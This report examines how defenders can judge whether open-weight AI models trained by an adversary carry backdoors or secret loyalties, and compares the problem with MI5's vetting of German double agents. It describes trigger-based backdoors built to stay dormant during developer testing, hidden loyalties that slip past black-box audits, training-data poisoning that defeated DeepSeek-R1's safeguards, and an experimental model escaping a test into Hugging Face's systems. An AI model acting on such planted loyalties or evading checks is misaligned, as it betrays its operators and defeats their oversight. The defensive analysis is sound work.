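# Verifying the loyalty of AI models first trained by an adversary

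## What it means to trust a model that an adversary trained

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". By 2026, Chinese companies were making most of the capable open-weight models, and well-known American businesses were running them.

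A company, government agency or laboratory can take weights trained by a hostile or unknown party, train them further for its own purposes, and deploy the result. This saves money because the original training accounts for most of the expense, but it is risky because whoever did that training also chose what it taught. What evidence could justify relying on such a model?

Intelligence services have faced a similar problem with people. During the Second World War, Britain used captured German spies against Germany and had to judge whether each one's new allegiance was real. Loyalty means less for a model than for a person. It means only that the model does what the party running it wants, including in any specific circumstances where the original trainer intended it to do something else.

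### From training to behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and the developer adjusts the weights after every error to make later predictions slightly better. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and how to write code. The developer then uses a much smaller set of examples and graded attempts to train the model to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse certain requests.

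Retraining is any further training that a defender does on weights received from someone else, such as fine-tuning on the defender's own customer records or safety training meant to suppress bad behaviour. It costs less than training a new model because it keeps nearly everything the model has already learned, but that may include unwanted behaviour.

The defender usually gets a file of weights and no record of how the developer produced them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) separates fully open-source models, which come with their code and training data, from open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models do not usually publish the training data, as Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The weights file for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, contains 2.8 trillion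 numbers, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which can be a word, a date, a topic or a situation. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, and the model learns the connection as it learns everything else. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights.

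Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a state using the technique to make a coding agent write exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software environment, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. If the developer's own testing seems likely to set off that trigger, the attacker can add a second condition, such as the name of a specific company, so that the backdoor stays dormant until both are present.

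A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one party's interests without disclosing it, and it doesn't require a fixed trigger or action. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that party the principal, which might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sorts cases by how broadly the loyalty activates and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A plain backdoor is narrow on both counts because it only produces a fixed output in response to a password. A model at the other extreme assesses every interaction for a chance to help its principal and chooses how to do so.

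This difference changes what a defender has to look for. A backdoor's attacker chooses the trigger and the action in advance, so the defender can look for a specific link between them, whereas an attacker who plants a broad loyalty supplies a goal and leaves the model to work out when and how to act on it as it runs. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that almost anything could serve as a trigger, but the list of actors who might plausibly plant a loyalty is finite, so a defender can at least check for each of them. Each check requires many varied scenarios to tell favouritism from noise.

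Researchers have already produced narrow loyalties in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained one into three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, and audits that used only the models' inputs and outputs mostly missed it. It is not yet known whether anyone can build a broad loyalty with current methods. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* gives one reason to doubt it, which is that training often generalises in unintended ways. In one well-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the resulting models endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. An adversary who tries to train in a hidden loyalty might similarly end up with a model that is conspicuously strange. This offers some reassurance about loyalties but little about simple backdoors, which are far easier to train.

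### Why nobody can read intentions off the weights

Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions, so an auditor with the source code can in principle find the line that sends passwords abroad. A model's weights contain no such line. Banerjee and Aarne explain that poisoned training examples become part of the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace in the finished system. The weights are also unlabelled, and each one contributes to a vast number of different outputs.

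Running the model gives better evidence, but only about the inputs that testers try, and they can't try them all. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and testing a million per second would take about three million years. Any workable search therefore has to rely on clues about where to look.

Observing a model's behaviour may not reveal whether anyone intended it. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of its own origin. An outsider with the weights would have seen the same behaviour if someone had planted it. So a defender who examines only the model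 may learn what it does and under which conditions, but will rarely learn why. Intent still matters in one respect, because a competent saboteur will try to keep planted behaviour from showing up in the defender's tests.

### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of "trusted" and "untrusted" models tend to merge three questions that need separate answers: who trained the model, whether it contains planted behaviour, and whether retraining has removed that behaviour.

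A model's provenance includes who trained it. A hostile trainer is only grounds for suspicion, and a friendly trainer does not guarantee that the model is safe, because outsiders can reach the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. DeepSeek was the victim, and a user who knew only who trained R1 would not have known about the tampering.

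One reproducible trigger is enough to show that a model has planted behaviour. If a thousand attempts to find a trigger fail, the model could still have one, and how much doubt remains depends on how good the attempts were.

Removal is the hardest of the three to establish. A defender who has found a backdoor can measure how often it fires before and after retraining, though a drop to zero might only mean that the trigger has become narrower. If the defender hasn't found one, the model passes the same tests before and after retraining, whether a backdoor was removed, survived, or never existed. Researchers therefore work with test models in which they plant a known behaviour, so that they can check whether retraining removed it.

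### Sabotage, bias and ordinary defects

A foreign model can behave objectionably without having been sabotaged. Sabotage, in the everyday sense, means deliberately planting any kind of harmful behaviour. (Banerjee and Aarne use the word only for degrading a model's abilities, and call planted behaviour "subversion".) The saboteur chooses when the harmful behaviour appears, so a low average error rate offers little reassurance.

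A model with a political bias, such as one that gives the Chinese Communist Party's line on Taiwan, shows that bias to everyone who asks. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as the least worrying form of subversion because evaluators can expose it by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly. Removing the bias is harder than finding it, but an organisation that knows about it can avoid using the model for those subjects. The bias may also reflect what a developer has to do to operate in its home country, rather than any intent to influence foreign users.

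Every model, wherever it comes from, also has ordinary defects, such as sometimes inventing facts or writing insecure code, and the usual remedies are review and testing. A defect is more suspicious when its frequency depends on a detail that should be irrelevant, such as who the customer is. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive in Beijing, but this could have been planted deliberately or could be a side effect of the model's political training.

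Widespread adoption of an adversary's models also carries a risk, even if the models have no hidden behaviour. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the Chinese state's direct use of AI systems from the leverage that comes with their widespread adoption, which grows even if Beijing does nothing (CNAS, 2026). Examining a model's weights cannot reveal this leverage, and retraining the model does not affect it.

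### Why defenders use such models anyway

Chinese open models are used on a very large scale. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion cumulative downloads to 723 million. Growth then continued. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, reports Hugging Face's August count for the year as about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Fortune (2026) gives a larger figure for Qwen of 3 billion downloads in the preceding six months, but CCPIT describes the 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms, which fits the Hugging Face numbers better.

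Downloads are a crude measure of use. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers counts once. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find the same trend in other measures. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. Among scientific papers that relied on a single model family, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight use.

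The number of derivatives, meaning models that other people have made by retraining a published one, may be the most informative figure for questions of trust. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. If something planted in a parent model survives retraining, its derivatives can inherit it, so these models share the risks of a few parents and can't be treated as independent.

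On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published the results of a joint investigation they had opened in April. Their example of what might go wrong is Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread among small carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think AI will be worse. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a model can pass from product to product under new names, keeping its original training while its origin goes undisclosed. The committees also found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

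There are twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- an initiative to build American open-weight models
- a standard for where models are sourced from
- an AI bill of materials, which would record the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
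- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

The bill of materials and the sourcing standard address provenance, and systematic evaluation addresses planted behaviour. Because of the ban, the government does not have to resolve either issue where a mistake would do the most harm.

The case against wider exclusion starts with the committees' own findings that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading closed ones. The committees also concede that no American open-weight model matches that combination. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and pays Alibaba nothing. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.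 DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American firms and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest, but that does not make the point about cost wrong.

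Control is another attraction of open-weight models. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model. Hall reports that it had first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. According to IANS, the committees also accept that customers' data is much less likely to reach China directly when a company hosts the model on American servers. But hosting doesn't change the weights, so a backdoored coding model writes the same flawed code on an American server as on a Chinese one.

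### What a clean test proves

Suppose a defender wants one of these models and has a test for planted behaviour. How much should the defender trust a clean result? The figures below are invented, and the 1% is not an estimate for any real model.

Say there is a 1% chance that a model is compromised. The test catches 90% of compromised models, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 are compromised. The test flags 90 of those and passes 10. It also passes 9,405 of the 9,900 sound models. Among everything that passes, the compromised share is 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%. With $p$ for the starting chance, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

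$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Now suppose the adversary knew about the test and designed around it, so that it catches only 20%.

| Invented figures, per 10,000 models | Test catches 90% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised and flagged | 90 | 20 |
| Compromised but passed | 10 | 80 |
| Sound but flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Sound and passed | 9,405 | 9,405 |
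| Chance of compromise after a clean result | 0.11% | 0.84% |
| Chance of compromise after a flag | 15% | 3.9% |

Against the forewarned adversary, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is disloyal only from 1% to 0.84%, which hardly justifies testing. Even when the test is good, about 85% of flagged models are sound, because sound models are so much more common. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that a model is disloyal.

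The defender also does not know which column applies. Catch rates come from test models in which researchers planted the behaviour, and an adversary can read the same papers. A defender who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 90% or 20% should treat the test as catching 55%, which leaves a suspicion of about 0.48% after a clean result. That is roughly half the original suspicion, whereas the published catch rate would have implied a ninefold reduction.

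The starting chance of compromise matters just as much. If it is 20%, a clean result lowers it to 2.6% with the good test but only to 17% with the evaded one. A second test helps if it fails for different reasons. Clean results from two tests that each catch 90% of compromised models, and whose misses are unrelated, would leave about a 1 in 9,000 chance of compromise. If the second test misses exactly the models that the first one missed, its clean result gives the defender no further assurance.

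The acceptable risk depends on the model's job. A chance of 0.84% is about one in 120. A company might accept that for a model that summarises support calls, where a person can catch a bad summary and the damage is small. It is too high for a model that writes control software for a power grid, because an adversary who had planted something would choose when to use it.

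## How Britain vetted and ran captured German agents, 1940 to 1945

During the Second World War, Britain had two ways of testing the loyalty of captured German spies, and they failed for different reasons. In the first, officers questioned each man, lived alongside him and formed an opinion. In the second, codebreakers read what his German employers were telling one another about him. Using both methods, MI5, the domestic security service, ran dozens of double agents, who pretended to work for Germany while deceiving it on Britain's behalf. Germany kept receiving their reports, but MI5 decided what went into them.

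The fullest inside account is by John Masterman, an Oxford historian who chaired the committee that approved the reports. He wrote it for MI5 in the summer of 1945, and it stayed secret for 27 years. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) makes the bold claim that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

### Capture and interrogation

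In the autumn of 1940, the Abwehr (German military intelligence) hurriedly sent agents to Britain ahead of a planned invasion. More than 25 landed between September and November, mostly by parachute or small boat. A typical agent carried about £200, enough for the month or two before German troops were due. Masterman thought that almost none of their radios would have reached Germany without help from British technicians. Their identity papers were also flawed, because the Germans had based them on details from an agent whom MI5 already controlled. According to The National Archives, some of the spies spoke no English, and the British detected nearly all of them. This was probably due more to poor German preparation than to MI5's skill, since MI5's in-house history, as quoted by MI5, described the organisation as "chaotic" when France fell.

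Many of the captured spies went to Camp 020, a secret interrogation centre in a Victorian mansion on Ham Common, outside London. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Monocled World War II Interrogator*, its commandant, Robin Stephens, had a reputation for breaking spies without touching them. Almost 500 prisoners passed through the camp. Stephens thought hitting a prisoner was cowardly and also impractical. In his history of the camp, quoted by josefjakobs.info, he argued that violence produces "answers to please", because a prisoner will lie to stop the beating and everything he says afterwards will rest on that lie.

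Interrogators could also check each spy's story against information from the others. An agent whom MI5 called SUMMER, who landed on 6 September 1940, gave information about a friend due to follow him, partly in return for a promise that the friend would live. The British were therefore expecting the friend, TATE, when he landed. Questions about the journey could also expose a lie. Masterman describes an interrogator who asked a supposed refugee about the ferry at a certain river. The man invented a boatman, but the crossing was a bridge.

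To use a parachutist as a double agent, MI5 had to catch him almost at once, before he could contact Germany. The capture had to stay almost entirely secret, since a newspaper report or pub gossip might reach the Abwehr. The man had to accept that working for Britain would save his life, and MI5 had to understand his code well enough to send convincing messages. Many promising cases failed on one of these points. Josef Jakobs broke his ankle on landing, word of his arrival spread widely, and he was defiant under questioning. A firing squad shot him in August 1941.

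MI5 generally opposed executions, because even a spy who couldn't transmit was useful as "a book of reference". It accepted some to maintain public confidence, and because the Germans would have become suspicious if every agent had apparently landed safely. Winston Churchill wanted more executions. HistoryNet counts nine between December 1940 and December 1941. So captured spies generally faced a death sentence if they refused to cooperate, and MI5 had to assume that any who agreed might regret it.

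### Running an agent

Running one cooperative parachutist could take half a dozen people. Masterman lists a full-time case officer, a wireless operator to monitor the agent's messages and perhaps send them, at least two guards, possibly an officer with a car to collect information, and a housekeeper to feed everyone. The case officer had to know the agent's invented life as well as his real one. If the agent had told his controllers in Hamburg three weeks earlier that he was down to his last £20, someone had to remember that he should now be pleading for money. MI5 kept exhaustive records to keep these stories consistent, and SNOW's file alone ran to 35 volumes.

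Case officers grew attached to their cases, which Masterman considered a real danger. He wanted the section's heads to set policy and each officer to handle no more than two major agents at once.

His first rule was that no message should go to the enemy without written approval from a competent authority. The agents had to send a lot of true information to keep the Germans' confidence, and MI5 could not judge on its own what was safe. If MI5 had revealed the location of an aircraft factory and the Germans had bombed it the following week, nobody would have let MI5 run agents again. From January 1941, the armed services, MI5 and MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) met weekly to settle such questions in the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. An agent might write a careful report on the airfield at Northolt, only for the Air Ministry to strike out three-quarters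 of it. The committee also caught contradictions between agents that could have exposed them.

This rule let MI5 rely less on the agent's loyalty, because officials outside his case read the text before Germany received it. He could still betray the operation by hiding a signal in an innocent-looking message or by escaping his guards.

Other rules were meant to make the agent believable. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 sent him there, or sent a substitute, to see what a nervous spy could see. If he went himself, he had real memories to draw on if he later met his German employers in Lisbon. Masterman also advised accepting double agents who turned up rather than trying to create them. Several times MI5 put forward an apparently ideal recruit for the Germans to discover, but they almost always ignored him. Abwehr officers preferred agents they had found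 themselves.

### The agent's history, and the risk of waiting for it

Before an agent sent anything, MI5 wanted his whole life story, from childhood on. Unwilling agents tended to hold something back in case Germany won. This might include a warning signal, such as an agreed phrase or way of writing the date, that would alert their handlers in Hamburg that they had been caught. A full history gave interrogators more to check. It also helped MI5 avoid mistakes in later messages, since the Germans might know things about the agent that MI5 did not.

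But taking weeks to check an agent's history was dangerous, because a spy who sends nothing for a month after landing looks like he has been captured. Masterman admits that the need to be thorough conflicted with the need to be quick. In practice MI5 started an agent once it was fairly sure of the main lines of his story, and made small changes to his messages, such as to the date format, word order or choice of words, to disrupt any signal he had hidden. This works against a signal the agent adds, but less well against one that consists of leaving something out. To gain time for more questioning, MI5 sometimes sent a single message and then faked a radio breakdown, which was plausible because German equipment was so bad.

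American officers whom MI5 had trained in its methods faced the same conflict in France. Cowden's *A Pioneering Experiment* describes the case of Juan Frutos, an Abwehr agent in Cherbourg whom the Allies arrested on 8 July 1944. He had stopped transmitting on 20 June. London wanted him brought to England for further interrogation, but the officers in France judged that he was unlikely to work against them and that more silence would look suspicious to the Germans. He was transmitting again by 25 July. Besides their own impression of him, the officers relied on decrypted German messages about him and the testimony of his former Abwehr handler.

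Radio agents posed another difficulty because an experienced listener can recognise an individual's touch on a Morse key. If the Germans had recorded an agent's style during training, he had to send the messages himself. When TATE fell ill in 1941, a British operator learned to imitate him. After that, MI5 let TATE help draft messages because it still needed his knowledge, but never let him touch the key again.

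### Why motive needed watching

SUMMER and TATE had trained together, landed in the same month and faced the same threat. SUMMER attempted suicide in captivity. In January 1941, left with only one guard, he half-strangled the man, tied him up and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe lashed to it, apparently hoping to paddle to Europe. The motorcycle broke down, and the British caught him at Ely hours later, after alerting much of England. Masterman writes that SUMMER would have wrecked the whole scheme if he had got away.

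After this, MI5 insisted that each agent have a case officer who was personally responsible for him and followed his moods from day to day. Masterman reasoned that a man who changes sides to save his life may despise himself for it months later and prefer death to further collaboration. Idleness made this worse, so MI5 tried to find every agent an ordinary job. It also agreed terms of payment early and gave voluntary agents a share of the money Germany sent.

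Captured agents were more useful when they helped willingly. The Germans once asked an agent how to distribute his late grandmother's estate. Only he knew the relatives and lawyers involved, so the case would have collapsed if he had been cooperating grudgingly.

TATE became one of the agents both sides trusted most. He worked in comparative freedom as a photographer and sent messages to Hamburg from October 1940 until within a day of the city's fall in May 1945. That spring, his false reports of minefields helped close 3,600 square miles of sea to German submarines. Masterman credits careful handling. He may be right, but two cases are too few to separate the effects of handling and temperament. MI5 could hardly have predicted from what it knew when the two men landed which one would attack his guard.

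Masterman also wanted to keep agents apart, so that if the Germans exposed one they would not automatically expose the rest. The Germans sometimes made this impossible by giving one agent another's address as a source of emergency money, and MI5 could hardly refuse the connection without arousing suspicion.

### What the Germans asked and paid

MI5 studied the German replies to the agents' messages for signs of whether the Germans believed them. Detailed questions implied that someone on the German side thought the answers worth having. In 1941 and early 1942, the Abwehr asked about 288 airfields and other air force sites. Changes in the questions also suggested what Germany was planning. In the autumn of 1940 the Abwehr asked about defences in the south-east, but by the following spring it was asking about rations and food imports, which suggested to MI5 that Germany was preparing for a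 long blockade instead of an invasion.

Germany sent its agents about £85,000 during the war. Masterman treated the amount paid to each agent as a rough but generally reliable measure of how much the Germans trusted that agent. The largest payment he describes went to TATE, who by the Germans' reckoning received £20,000 in the summer of 1941 through an arrangement MI5 had invented.

Neither sign is conclusive, because an enemy who has realised that an agent is under control can keep asking him questions and sending him money to hide the discovery. MI5 needed evidence that the agent could not influence, and preferably evidence that the Germans did not know they were giving away.

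### Decrypted messages as an independent check

Britain kept its wartime codebreaking secret until the mid-1970s, so Masterman could refer only to "secret sources". HistoryNet describes much of what he left out. By April 1940 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were beginning to read the pencil-and-paper ciphers that the Abwehr gave its agents. The Abwehr's more important stations used a version of the Enigma cipher machine, and the codebreakers could not read those messages until Dilly Knox worked out the machine's wiring at the end of 1941. His section later decrypted 140,000 messages.

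The double agents helped Britain break the Abwehr's Enigma traffic. When an agent reported to an Abwehr station, the station often repeated his report to headquarters in Enigma. MI5 already had the original words, which gave codebreakers a much better chance of working out how the message was enciphered. Once Knox's section could read the traffic, MI5 could follow an agent's report to Berlin and see how the Germans interpreted it. The decrypts also warned of new arrivals and led directly to the capture of seven of 23 agents whom Germany sent in 1941.

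HistoryNet also describes the decrypts as a constant check on whether the turned agents were trying to switch sides again. If an agent had slipped a warning past his case officer, the station that received it would probably have told Berlin, and Bletchley might have read that message. The agent could not have prevented this, but interception was far from certain because stations also used landlines and couriers.

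The GARBO case shows how much the British could settle using the decrypts. Juan Pujol Garcia, the Spaniard later codenamed GARBO, offered to work for the British, who turned him down. He then persuaded the Abwehr in Madrid to send him to Britain as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and wrote imaginary reports using a guidebook and an old railway timetable. When he told a British officer what he was doing, the British turned him away again.

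In February 1942 officers in London were puzzling over decrypted reports from an agent supposedly in Britain, who described convoys that did not exist and thought Glaswegians would do anything "for a liter of wine". The reports matched Pujol's story exactly. On 2 April Bletchley read a message relaying his report of an invented convoy to Malta, and then read orders for German naval units to intercept it. Three weeks later the British smuggled him into England.

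An interrogator with only Pujol's own account might never have believed him, but Britain also had decrypted German messages that supported it. The Germans could have staged those messages only if they knew Britain was reading their cipher, and then they would surely have changed it. They had also sent real forces after a convoy he had invented, which would have been a wasteful way to make a false agent believable. Pujol, codenamed GARBO, was working against Germany before MI5 had any power over him, and he later invented a network of about thirty sub-agents. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, he reported that they were a feint and that the main attack would come at Calais. Seven German divisions stayed away from Normandy for two weeks, though his report was only one part of a much larger deception.

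The decrypts were so secret that some members of the Twenty Committee did not officially know of them until June 1942. Masterman complained that this made discussions of an agent's reliability unreal, because those members lacked the most relevant evidence.

### SNOW, whose allegiance MI5 never settled

SNOW was Arthur Owens, a Welsh-born electrical engineer who sold batteries in Germany. He began reporting to British intelligence in 1936, and later that year the British intercepted a letter from him to a Hamburg address they knew the Abwehr used. Owens admitted he had joined the Germans but said he had done it to penetrate their service. For three years he reported to both sides, although the British repeatedly warned him off. Shortly before the war, his wife told the police that he was helping Germany and had threatened to kill her if she talked. Special Branch, the security arm of London's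 police, arrested him on 4 September 1939, and within days he was sending messages to Hamburg from a prison cell.

In *Double Agent Snow*, Parra (2023) uses the MI5 files, which opened in 2001, to examine Snow's motives. Snow needed money, liked excitement, and resented Britain because he believed it had cheated his family out of the rewards for an anti-Zeppelin shell. Parra finds no sign that ideology motivated him.

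Problems arose when SNOW travelled. In May 1940 he set out by trawler to meet his Abwehr case officer, Nikolaus Ritter, in the North Sea. BISCUIT, an MI5 informer posing as a recruit, went with him. SNOW seems to have thought BISCUIT was a real German agent, so he pretended to be a loyal Nazi spy to protect himself. This convinced BISCUIT that SNOW was about to betray them both, so he locked SNOW in the cabin and turned the boat round. When they landed, MI5 found documents on SNOW that he should not have had. It concluded that much of the trouble had been a misunderstanding and carried on with the case.

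In early 1941 SNOW went to Lisbon to see Ritter again, and another MI5 agent, CELERY, followed. SNOW said on his return that Ritter had accused him of working for the British and that he had confessed. He also said he had warned CELERY, who still went on to Germany and returned unharmed. CELERY denied being warned. The two men brought back £10,000 from the Germans, which would be odd if SNOW had just confessed.

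MI5 questioned them together and separately without resolving the matter. One officer wrote that SNOW was a case for "a brain specialist". A doctor MI5 brought in to examine him called him "a consummate liar", which Parra notes goes beyond a medical opinion. Masterman thought it most likely that SNOW had invented the confrontation because his position had become too complicated for him. The timing was also bad, because the British could not read the Abwehr's Enigma messages until Knox's success about nine months later.

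After the war, Ritter denied the confrontation but agreed that the case was effectively over, according to the National Archives' *Selected Historical Papers from the SNOW case*. An annotated transcription of an MI5 file, *Arthur-Owens-page-4* (2021), gives his account to an interrogator in May 1946. Ritter said that the trawler episode and the ease with which SNOW obtained wartime passages to Lisbon had already shaken his faith in SNOW. He had not accused SNOW outright but thought his own manner must have made the suspicion obvious. He also said that CELERY had admitted in Hamburg to being a British counter-espionage agent and had offered to work for Germany, and that he, Ritter, had sent both men home with instructions for a "Triple Cross".

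If that is right, MI5 may have suspected the wrong man. It locked up SNOW and sent CELERY on another trip to Lisbon. But CELERY may have made his offer as a ruse, since MI5 had asked him to get inside the German service. Ritter's account is also open to doubt, because he was a prisoner explaining away a failure. His interrogator believed him, though, and thought Ritter had handled his agents too slackly to know much more.

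The £10,000 surprised Ritter. He said he had given the pair £300 or £400, and could only suppose that the rest came from the Abwehr's sabotage section, which he hadn't told about his doubts. So the money, one of the strongest reasons for thinking that the Germans still trusted SNOW, may have shown only that the sabotage section didn't know Ritter had doubts.

MI5 acted without ever settling the question. It had SNOW tell Hamburg that his health had collapsed, then closed his case along with those of BISCUIT, CELERY and a photographer called CHARLIE. SNOW was interned until September 1944. The damage could have been far worse, because SNOW was at the centre of the early network. His organisation had paid SUMMER and sent money to TATE, so a suspicious officer in Hamburg had good reason to doubt them too. By his own account, Ritter was about to leave for North Africa and wanted to "leave something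 behind him". His interrogator took this to mean that Ritter hoped nobody would admit the case was dead until he had gone.

SNOW had still been extremely useful. His radio traffic gave the codebreakers one of their first ways into Abwehr ciphers, and the false details he sent the Germans for identity papers helped MI5 catch other spies. He did not need to be loyal for any of this, as long as he was sending approved messages under supervision. MI5 came to depend on his loyalty when it let him meet the Germans out of its sight.

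### How complete was the control?

In July 1942 Lieutenant-Colonel T. A. Robertson, who ran the double-agent section, told his superiors that it controlled every active German network in Britain. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, an essay on a website about intelligence history, casts doubt on this. It notes that Michael Howard, the official historian, wrote only that the radio security service had "discovered no uncontrolled agents operating", a narrower claim. It also cites an August 1940 diary entry by MI5's head of counter-espionage about a Dutch "refugee", omitted from the usual accounts, who had already been sending information to Germany by radio.

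The most awkward case is Willem ter Braak, a Dutch parachutist. A parachute turned up in a Buckinghamshire field on 3 November 1940, but the local police forgot to tell the regional security officer. Ter Braak rented rooms in Cambridge and lived there for months. On 1 April 1941 someone found his body in an air-raid shelter, apparently a suicide after his money ran out. Masterman believed that ter Braak never made contact with Germany and was perhaps the only agent to escape capture. Coldspur's essay says that, on a first reading, his file suggests he probably did transmit until his batteries ran low, but it questions that whole account, especially the suicide.

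Other stories of undetected spies have proved unreliable. A 1958 book described a German agent called Hans Schmidt who roamed England until 1945, but Coldspur shows that his adventures are a garbled version of those of TATE, whose real name was Wulf Schmidt.

It is also uncertain what the Germans really believed. GARBO's message of 9 June 1944 took about two hours to send, while British agents in occupied Europe had orders to stay on the air for less than five minutes. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* cites historians who think that the length of the transmission alone should have given him away. It also quotes David Kenyon's warning that a report the Abwehr believed did not necessarily persuade the German high command.

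After the war, the Allies searched German records for anything that MI5 had missed. Norman Holmes Pearson, a wartime American counter-intelligence officer who wrote the foreword to Masterman's book, reported that the records contained nothing to shake British confidence. Pearson had worked with the British and does not list the files, but Masterman cites specific ones. In a paper of August 1941, the German air ministry accepted forged British documents as genuine and concluded, as MI5 had wanted, that it should bomb airfields instead of towns. Another report showed that some Abwehr officials had deliberately ignored suspicions about their agents, because a corrupt agent was better for an officer's career than no agent.

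MI5 had seen signs of this during the war. It once ran a Belgian seaman, SCRUFFY, with deliberate and obvious blunders, hoping the Germans would see that he was a double agent and conclude that the British were bad at running them, but the Germans went on trusting him. They also gave another agent, TRICYCLE, the name of a man they described as their best and most secret agent in Britain. TRICYCLE proved his good faith by passing the name to MI5, for whom the man was already working.

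The evidence that Germany believed the agents is strong. The evidence that there were no others is good, though there is at least one exception, ter Braak. Masterman limited his claim to the period between the fall of France in 1940, when Britain lost easy contact with the Continent, and the army's return in 1944. He also thought that the circumstances had been extraordinarily lucky and would not recur. He was uneasy about explaining the result by British cleverness and German stupidity, and asked whether the Germans might have been "equally successful in turning our weapon" against Britain, using its own spies abroad. They had succeeded in the Netherlands, where they ran captured British radio operators.

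## Agents who were turned back without their handlers noticing

While MI5 was running Germany's agents in Britain, the Abwehr was running British agents in the Netherlands. Most belonged to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain had set up in July 1940 to encourage sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. From March 1942 the Abwehr used captured SOE radio operators to ask SOE headquarters in London for more agents and weapons, which headquarters kept sending for more than a year. The operation became known as the Englandspiel, or "England game".

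SOE had prepared for the capture of its operators by giving each one a security check, a small deliberate mistake to make in every genuine message. A captured operator could give up his code and transmit for the Germans, as long as he left out the check. London would then know that he was a prisoner and might be able to deceive the Germans through him. The first operators caught followed these instructions.

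### How the Englandspiel worked

Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, in November 1941. TracesOfWar's *England game* describes a badly prepared mission, with the two men wearing identical clothes and carrying obviously forged identity cards. They did not make radio contact with London until January. By then Taconis's resistance contacts included an informer for Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr's counter-espionage chief in the country. The Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942.

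The Germans already understood the British code system from earlier arrests, and Lauwers gave up his own code within hours. His security check was a misspelling at the sixteenth letter of a message, or at a multiple of sixteen. He told the Germans that the check was writing "stip" or "step" for "stop", which satisfied them. On 19 March he sent his first message under their control, without the real check.

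Lauwers had used the check correctly in all 17 messages he sent before his capture. MI6, which then handled SOE's radio traffic, noticed the omission and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. Eight days later the agent Arnold Baatsen jumped from a British aircraft, and the informer was waiting for him with the correct password.

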